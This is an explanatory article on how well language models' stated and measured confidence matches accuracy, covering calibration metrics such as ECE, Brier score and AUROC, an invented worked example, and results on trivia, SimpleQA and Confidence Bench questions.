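# How well language models' confidence matches the truth, from common knowledge to plausible but uncertain claims

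## What confidence, calibration and the uncertain middle mean

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Companies train such models further to act as assistants, and people now ask them all kinds of questions. Their answers are written in the same fluent prose whether they are right or wrong. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. As long as models produce such statements, people who rely on them need to know roughly how likely each answer is to be correct.

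Confidence is the probability that a model gives, in whatever form, that a claim or answer is correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them are true. Psychologists were measuring human judgement this way by the 1970s and mostly found people overconfident (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). Measuring calibration is harder for language models because researchers can get a probability from a model in at least four ways, and the results often differ.

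### Four readings of confidence

The most direct reading is token probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To get the probability of a whole answer, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens before it:

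$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\prod_{i} P(t_i\mid \text{question},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a fifty-word answer in which each word has a probability of 0.8, which gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.000014. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which removes the penalty for length.

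Averaging does not correct for the effect of wording, though. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that token probability measures uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, not over the claim itself. When a claim can be worded in many good ways, each wording may be improbable. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the question was how to describe somebody who had practised for months for a driving exam. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.04 when the word was "devoted" and 0.94 when it was "dedicated".

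One way around this problem is to have the model judge an answer after producing it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues first had a model answer a question. They then put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of the option "True", which they called P(True). Because this is the probability of a single token, it isn't split among paraphrases of the same answer. But the model has to judge an answer that it already gave enough probability to generate. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50%, which is uninformative. It improved when the researchers also showed the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

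Stated confidence, which researchers often call verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to write a rating such as "61%" or "medium" after its answers to arithmetic problems. Most later researchers just ask for a number, but others supply a list of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. The main advantage of stated confidence is that it needs no access to the model's workings, so ordinary users can get it too. Phrases without numbers attached are riskier because, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the ranges that human readers assign to hedging words do not match the models' confidence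 in the answers containing them.

Sample agreement is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The answers can vary because assistants normally pick each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the measure as $f^*/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $f^*$ is the number that give the most common answer. Keeling and Street illustrate it with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher, sample agreement is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%.

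The token probability of the same answer can vary widely with the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for a guess and a probability. The order of the answers also changed, so the difference was more than a shift in scale. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the choice of preceding text determined whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. This probably explains part of the disagreement in earlier research, where some teams found stated confidence better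 and others found token probability better.

A weakness of stated confidence is that the model produces it like any other text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two patterns of activity inside models, one that goes with being right and one that goes with writing a high number. As directions in the space of the model's internal states, the two patterns are almost at right angles (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). So a model can carry usable information about its own accuracy that hardly affects the number it writes down.

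Sample agreement can't reveal an error that a model repeats in every sample. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison of two models on 100 trivia questions, drawing three extra answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the error in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence was clearly better at identifying errors. On 50 very hard science questions, however, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that sample agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, while stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to withhold, though there were too few questions to be sure of any of these differences. No single measure of confidence seems to be best, so a result about "the model's confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which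 measure and prompt produced it.

Keeling and Street raise a more basic doubt about whether any of these numbers reflects how strongly the model believes its answer, supposing that models have beliefs at all. They think it quite possible that the usual techniques fail to measure this. Calibration does not depend on whether they are right. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, and its numbers would be just as useful to someone deciding whether to check an answer.

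### Scoring confidence against the truth

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

No finite test can check this for every $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten (0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on). In each bin they compare average confidence with accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. (When the model judges claims that somebody else supplies, they use the share of claims that are true instead.) A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin,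 so a point far from the diagonal may be based on very few answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so a given ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, a mix of both. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. ECE also changes somewhat with the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin,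 while others use bins of equal width.

The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true with frequency $q$ and the model gives each one confidence $p$. The expected score is then $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The first term is zero only when $p=q$, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero. For example, a model that answers four-option questions at random and gives 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration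 for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use the general version of this split, into calibration error and remaining variance, and conclude that a model can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated.

AUROC measures something else, namely how well confidence sorts right from wrong. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection.) Take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, and a tie counts as half:

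$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so if a model halved all of them, its AUROC would not change, even if its calibration became much worse.

### Two meanings of "middle"

The words "extreme" and "middle" can describe either claims or numbers, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Among claims, one extreme is common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Such facts appear so often and so consistently in the training text that a model is very likely to learn them. The other extreme is plain falsehood, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Peru. The uncertain middle contains plausible claims that either the model's knowledge or the world's evidence does not settle.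 A model may have no way to work out a minor official's birthday, even though somebody knows it. Whether a particular supplement eases a particular complaint may be something nobody knows yet.

On the confidence scale, the extremes are numbers near 0% and 100%, and the middle is the stretch around 50%.

A perfectly calibrated model would generally assign middling confidence to unsettled claims, where being unsure is the right response. A model makes an error if it assigns 95% confidence to such claims when only 60% of them are true. It can also make an error by assigning middling confidence to common knowledge.

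ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote some questions to which no amount of reading could supply the answer. One asks for the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day, with four options to choose from. Someone with no clue should answer 25%. Many of the models they tested did state 25% on questions of this kind, but they also picked the right option far more often than one time in four, presumably because some options were likelier than others. They were underconfident, in other words, and a humble number was not automatically a calibrated one.

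That example also shows that the right confidence depends on how many answers are possible. It is 50% for a true-or-false question when you have nothing to go on, and about 0.3% for a blind guess at somebody's birthday. The birthday guess belongs to the uncertain middle, even though the right confidence in it is close to zero.

Models also differ in how much of the confidence scale they use. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spread its stated confidence over the whole range. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost always gave numbers near 25% or above 80%, and it had by far the worst Brier score of the 15 models, 0.367 against 0.103 for Claude. A model that never uses the middle of the scale cannot express moderate doubt, though using the middle does not prove that a model is well calibrated.

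### An invented example

A model can score well overall while its confidence in plausible claims is of little use. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model judges 1,000 claims of three kinds.

| Kind of claim (invented) | Claims | Confidence | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common truths | 400 | 99% | 396 | 99% | none |
| Plain falsehoods | 300 | 1% | 3 | 1% | none |
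| Plausible claims | 300 | 85% | 180 | 60% | 25 points |

(A few of the supposed truths are false and a few of the supposed falsehoods true, as happens in any large collection.) Calibration is perfect for the first two kinds. For the plausible claims, confidence is 25 points too high. The ECE is

$$0.4\times 0+0.3\times 0+0.3\times 0.25=0.075$$

which looks respectable. It is so low because 70% of the test consists of claims on which the model makes no calibration error. In fact the ECE here is just 0.25 times the share of plausible claims. A tester who included 100 of them in the thousand would report 0.025, and one who used nothing else would report 0.25, all for the same model with the same habits.

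AUROC looks even better, at 0.946. The 579 true claims and 421 false ones form 243,759 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 218,592 of these pairs, and another 24,075 are ties, which count as half. But nearly all of that success comes from comparing claims of different kinds, such as a common truth with a plain falsehood. Every plausible claim has the same confidence, 85%, so all 21,600 pairs within that group are ties and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The model's confidence therefore can't help a reader decide which plausible claims to believe. These pairs barely lower the overall AUROC because they make up only 9% of the total.

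In the plausible group, the model's confidence is too high and does not separate true claims from false ones. Correcting the first fault does not correct the second. If the model lowered its confidence from 85% to 60%, the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.079, but the AUROC would stay the same, both overall and within the group. A model could even have an ECE of zero by giving every one of the thousand claims the same confidence of 57.9%, the overall share of true ones. That confidence would provide no information about any particular claim, which the fairly poor Brier score of 0.244 would reflect.

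Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If we add 500 easy claims to the example, all of them true, and the model is only 85% confident in each, the bin at 85% now contains 800 claims, of which 680, or exactly 85%, are true. The ECE is zero, although the model is overconfident about the original 300 claims and underconfident about the 500 easy ones. This is a realistic worry because people are often overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Detommaso and colleagues make the same point with a model that is overconfident about its academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated over the two together.

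Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found such cancelling in real data. They show a model with an ECE of only 0.02 across five subjects combined but a higher ECE in each subject alone. On a standard exam of 57 subjects, LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, also had a lower ECE overall than in most of the individual subjects.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines certainty scores computed from models' token probabilities while they reason through problems. One such score had an AUROC of 0.799 over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, but only 0.583, not far above chance, when both attempts were at the same question. About 99% of the pairs joined attempts at different questions, so the overall figure mostly reflected how well the score separated easy questions from hard ones. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds that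 the usual test design, with only one attempt per question, cannot detect this weakness because it produces no same-question pairs.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, re-examined 35 ways of scoring uncertainty on 11,019 saved answers from one model. They found 66 cases in which one method beat another within each of four tasks but lost to it on some mixture of those tasks.

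Kim and Kang provide the closest real match to the invented plausible group. They gave models answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. The models gave answers taken from other questions 18% on average, so they could detect answers that were out of place. But they rated plausible wrong answers only about 6 percentage points lower than correct ones, and gave both the same number in 46% of pairs. The models in the main experiment were small, with 7 to 9 billion adjustable parameters, and larger ones may well separate the two better. Still, an average over a whole test would have hidden this problem, so confidence results need to be broken down by kind of claim.

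The following cases test a thesis with two parts. The first is that language models usually, and rightly, give high confidence to widely known truths and low confidence to plain falsehoods. The second is that their confidence is less reliable for claims that sound plausible but may be false. It can be too high or too low for these claims as a group, or it can fail to separate the true ones from the false ones. Evidence that models are badly underconfident about easy facts, or that they estimate intermediate probabilities well when those probabilities can be known, would count against the thesis. The thesis may also hold for some models and not others, because post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also change confidence.

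## Quiz questions about well-known facts

The best evidence that a language model's confidence can be trusted comes from quiz questions with settled answers. Much of the later research builds on a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which introduced P(True). They tested four base models, trained only to predict text, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

### Choosing from a list, and judging true or false

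In the multiple-choice test, the researchers gave the model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. Their example question is "Who was the first president of the United States?", with the options Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. Like P(True), this format avoids the problem of paraphrases, because the model answers with a single letter.

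The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on a large and varied collection of quiz questions, and even on logic puzzles that were hard for it. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included five worked examples. Across the tasks in the largest collection, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

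A list of options helps a lot, though, because the model only has to decide which option fits best, not whether any is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this.

They then tried a true/false test. For each question, they took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong option and asked about each separately, so half of the proposed answers were true. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. This is slight evidence against the thesis that near-certain judgements are the reliable ones.

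A bigger problem is that a random wrong option may be easy to reject. If a model gives Michael Jackson a 1% chance of having been the first US president, we can't infer what probability it would give John Adams. If most of the wrong options are as implausible as Jackson, the test consists largely of common truths and obvious falsehoods, and good calibration on it is little evidence of good calibration on plausible claims. Many quiz writers do include plausible wrong options, but the published curve combines them with the implausible ones.

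How well a model tells right answers from wrong ones can depend heavily on which wrong answers it is shown. Kim and Kang's small models easily spotted wrong answers taken from other questions. But when the wrong answers were quiz options that another model had actually given, the small models' confidence in the right answer was only about 8 percentage points higher. These models stated their confidence as a number, while Anthropic's gave a token probability, so the figure does not apply directly to Anthropic's models.

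### Judging their own answers

A model's own mistakes should be harder for it to catch than random wrong options. Kadavath and colleagues had their models answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems, passages with a missing word, maths word problems and programming tasks, then measured P(True) for each answer.

With twenty worked examples from the same test, calibration became reasonable. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. The extra examples improved calibration but barely improved AUROC, so perhaps they mostly showed the models how often answers of that kind are right.

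The researchers also had models judge answers from models of other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier for every model to judge. This must be partly because weaker models make cruder mistakes. But Kim and Kang found that models also tend to favor their own wrong answers. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own answer about 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one.

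Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, called P(IK) for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "know" and 10 marked "don't know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for fill-in-the-word passages. Its calibration on other tasks was often poor, mostly because the predictions were too low.

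P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

P(IK) could measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what a particular model knows. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right. The other model's averages were 48% and 41%. P(IK) therefore reflects some self-knowledge, but probably mostly general difficulty. That may be good enough for a user deciding whether to check an answer. Trained predictors of this kind still do well. In *On Calibration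 of Large Language Models* (2026), a trained probe had Brier scores of 0.10 to 0.12 on trivia for three open models, against 0.12 to 0.27 for stated confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, but the public mostly uses assistants. In a quick experiment, they tested models that had also gone through training with human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated, as one might expect if such training pushes probability towards whatever earns the most reward. A simple correction largely fixed the problem on three tests. The researchers raised the "temperature" to 2.5, which means raising each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling so that the total is 1:

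$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/2.5}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/2.5}}$$

With two options, for instance, adjusting the temperature changes 99% against 1% to 86% against 14%. The same option stays the most likely, so accuracy does not change. The training had evidently exaggerated the usable information without destroying it. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could repair.

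### A trivia test from September 2026

Meyer and colleagues report some of the most favourable figures for current assistants. They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. They dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. Of the remaining 99, DeepSeek got 90 right and Claude got 91.

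Each model gave its answer and its confidence in the same reply. In a separate request, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. They call this P(True), but the table below calls it a later rating because the model wrote the number out. Sample agreement is the share of three further answers that matched the first.

| Model | Measure | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
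|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Later rating | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Sample agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Later rating | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sample agreement | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |

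The confidence that both models stated with their answers was very good. Assigning every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy would give Brier scores of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Claude. The models' stated confidence scored clearly better, so it carried information about which answers were correct.

DeepSeek had just given well-calibrated numbers for the same answers, but its later rating was much worse calibrated. The later rating averaged 78%, while 91% of the answers were right. The thesis does not predict this underconfidence about easy facts.

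The wording of the request also affected the ratings. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for the later rating in two other ways, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once as the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from 1. On average the rating changed by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the rating crossed 80%, so a system that withheld answers rated below 80% would have treated them differently. Some of the change in Claude's ratings may be random, since the researchers could not control its temperature.

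Sample agreement was the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones because the model repeated some errors in every sample, including a misattribution involving a boxer and a wrong origin for the ambulance. Some such errors may be popular false beliefs that appear repeatedly in the training text.

The researchers also asked DeepSeek for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Claude compared the claims with the people's Wikipedia articles without seeing the confidence, and the researchers checked every claim that it marked as contradicted. The articles supported 83 claims, contradicted 5 and did not settle 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which had at least 90%. The AUROC was a respectable 0.884, but readers would be unlikely to take 83% confidence as a warning that a claim was false.

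### How wrong labels imitate overconfidence

These figures depend on careful marking. Before Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy was 86% and Claude's 88%. Automatic matching had rejected "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell". The official answer to another question wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. In all, four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Claude's 12 were correct answers.

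A correct answer that the marker rejects looks like an overconfident error. Suppose a model is 98% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 98 right. If the marker wrongly rejects four of those, measured accuracy falls to 94%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 4 points. Such marking errors can also hide underconfidence. DeepSeek's later rating was about 13 points below its corrected accuracy, but would have looked only about 8 points too low against the uncorrected accuracy of 86%.

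The effect on AUROC can be larger still. If DeepSeek's four rejected answers had about the same confidence as its other correct ones, then without the hand check its AUROC would have been about

$$\frac{9\times 0.956+4\times 0.5}{13}\approx 0.82$$

and the same sum gives about 0.82 for Claude. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a general formula for labels that are wrong at random with probability $p$: the measured AUROC is the true one times $(1-2p)$, plus $p$. With 4% of labels wrong, it would take 0.956 down only to 0.92. But the formula suits a test with about as many right answers as wrong ones. On an easy quiz the right answers outnumber the wrong ones ten to one, so a few bad labels can make up a large share of the apparent errors.

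Random labelling mistakes affect all measures of confidence alike. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that mistakes correlated with confidence are worse, because they favour some measures over others. For example, some automatic markers penalise long answers, and the token probability of a whole answer also falls with length. Token probability then appears to detect errors partly because both it and the markers' grades depend on length.

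Bad labels are common. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined parts of 15 older tests, mostly of reasoning and reading. On most of the tests, they attributed more than half of the models' failures to faulty questions or labels, though real failures remained on most of the tests after cleaning. The faults also spread because test builders copy labels from older tests (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026).

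Meyer and colleagues hand-checked only the answers marked wrong, so their check could raise measured accuracy but never lower it. If the marker accepted any wrong answers, those are still counted as correct.

### How little eight or nine errors can show

For each wrong answer, some share of the right answers have higher confidence, and AUROC is the average of those shares. With nine wrong answers, each one accounts for a ninth of the result. If DeepSeek had made one more error, with higher confidence than any of its correct answers, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.956 to 0.86. With one more such error, Claude's would have fallen from 0.937 to 0.83. Both drops are much larger than the 0.019 gap between the models, so the gap isn't evidence of a real difference.

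ECE has a different problem with small samples, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that its measured ECE on 200 items was consistently well above zero. If answers were grouped ten to a bin, as Meyer and colleagues' were, a perfectly calibrated model that was 98% sure of 80 answers and 60% sure of another 20 would have an average ECE of about 0.05. So Meyer and colleagues' figures of 0.029 and 0.048 are compatible with perfect calibration, but also with moderate miscalibration that 99 questions are too few to detect.

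A larger trivia test gave worse results. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) put 750 TriviaQA questions to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked their answers by matching them to the reference answers, and then asked the models for the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.194 and an AUROC of only 0.606. Claude did better, at 0.077 and 0.703.

Marking errors may explain part of the difference. If the true AUROC were 0.95 for both models, about 55% of the Claude answers marked wrong would have to be correct, which is conceivable given what Vendrow and colleagues found elsewhere. For GPT-5.4 the figure would be about 76%, which seems high. GPT-5.4's confidence was probably a worse guide to its mistakes than Claude's, and even a recent assistant may not be well calibrated on trivia.

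Trivia questions aren't common knowledge to every model, either. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, answered only 54% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and its 30-billion-parameter relative answered 73%. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.859, but it was poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.255 and 0.181.

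## Questions about obscure facts

Many texts repeat the answer to a typical trivia question, but the answer to an obscure one may appear on only a page or two of a model's training text. A model that has not memorised the answer usually cannot work it out from anything else, so it should have low confidence or decline to answer. In most tests, confidence falls on such questions, but much less than accuracy does. Some recent models are an exception.

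### SimpleQA and its two calibration tests

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions chosen to be hard for its own models. Examples include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold (23 October 2018). About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people.

For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator had to arrive at the same answer independently. Each question's writer also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one of them was wrong.

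On the finished set, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right less often, 29%, but it declined 35% of the questions and so gave far fewer wrong answers. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest accuracy of the eight models, 43%. The grading gave no credit for hedging, so a response that named the right footballer and then tentatively added a wrong one counted as incorrect.

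Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. That error rate matters much less here than it would on an easy quiz, because the models made so many real errors.

In the first of two calibration tests, the researchers asked models for a best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but accuracy was consistently well below the stated confidence. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller "mini" versions.

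In the second test, each model answered every question 100 times, and its confidence was measured by how often its answers agreed. This measure matched accuracy better than the one in the first test. Accuracy rose with agreement for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, sample agreement was the worst measure for detecting errors. This may be partly because they drew only three extra answers per question, but the kind of error probably matters too. A popular false belief can produce the same wrong answer every time. When a model is guessing the day an album went gold, it is more likely to give a different date each time, and the disagreement shows that it is guessing.

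Choosing questions that models get wrong can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. If a tester keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model will look 80 points overconfident. SimpleQA's selection rule was much milder, since a question needed only one wrong answer out of four to qualify, and the four answers came from different versions of the models. Selection should also have distorted sample agreement, yet o1-preview's sample agreement roughly matched its accuracy. Selection therefore probably explains only part of the overconfidence in the models' stated confidence.

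### What a list of options changes

One model wrongly answered the question about the Rosenblatt Award with "Geoffrey Hinton" and gave a confidence of 93%. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives this example and tests whether models, like people, become less overconfident when they have to consider alternative answers.

Chhikara asked nine models questions in two forms. In the open form, the model had to produce an answer and a confidence. In the other, it chose from four shuffled options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Here are the SimpleQA results for four of the models. The last column is not in the study. It is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence that those two figures allow.

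| Model | Form | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Open | 35% | 0.450 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | Options | 73% | 0.037 | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Open | 20% | 0.612 | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Options | 65% | 0.165 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 6% | 0.799 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Options | 45% | 0.367 | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 7% | 0.631 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Options | 50% | 0.285 | 79% |

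ECE fell for all nine models, and Chhikara concludes that explicit options help to recalibrate confidence. The last column suggests a different explanation, which is that the questions became easier and accuracy moved closer to a level of confidence that had been too high and did not fall much. If a model is overconfident across the whole scale, as most of these probably were on questions this hard, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence barely changed for GPT-4 Turbo, fell by 3 or 4 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and rose for Llama 4 Scout. These sums are approximate, partly because the models declined some of the open questions.

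Lucky guesses account for part of the gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o had known the same 35% of answers and picked at random for the rest, it would have scored

$$0.351+\tfrac14\times 0.649\approx 51\%$$

It actually scored 73%. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives 29%, but the model scored 45%. Either the models could identify some correct answers in a list that they could not produce unaided, or some of the wrong options were easy to reject. The list did not always help, though, as GPT-4o chose the wrong option on 137 questions that it had answered correctly in the open form.

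Chhikara also used 1,000 TriviaQA questions, on which the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 96% but also slightly raised its ECE, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suspects that the options inflated its confidence, but overconfidence can explain only part of the error. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by only about 4 points on average. At least 0.038 of the ECE must therefore come from answers in which GPT-4o was underconfident. This fits the pattern on SimpleQA, where accuracy also changed much more than confidence.

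The open questions show the same pattern across levels of difficulty. Between TriviaQA and SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 90% to 35%, while its average confidence dropped less than a third as much, from about 97% to about 80%, again assuming that it was overconfident throughout. FaVIQ, a set of moderately hard questions based on what people really wanted to look up, came in between, with an accuracy of 56% and an ECE of 0.315.

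### Confidence Bench: four kinds of hard question

Both of those studies relied on questions that had already caught out at least one OpenAI model. For Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant wrote all 200 questions by hand without help from a language model, so there was apparently no such selection. The questions are private, which keeps them out of training data, and each has four options. There are 50 in each of four categories:

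- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after somebody puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
- High-precision mathematics, where one slip in a long calculation leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*.
- Unknowable questions, such as the one about the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day.

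Only word lookup tests obscure facts in the sense that SimpleQA does. The book is famous, but hardly anybody would write about the fifth word of one of its chapters. The unknowable questions are a more extreme case.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models through the questions three times. One volunteer also answered them, with internet access and a minute for each. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing at 25% confidence.

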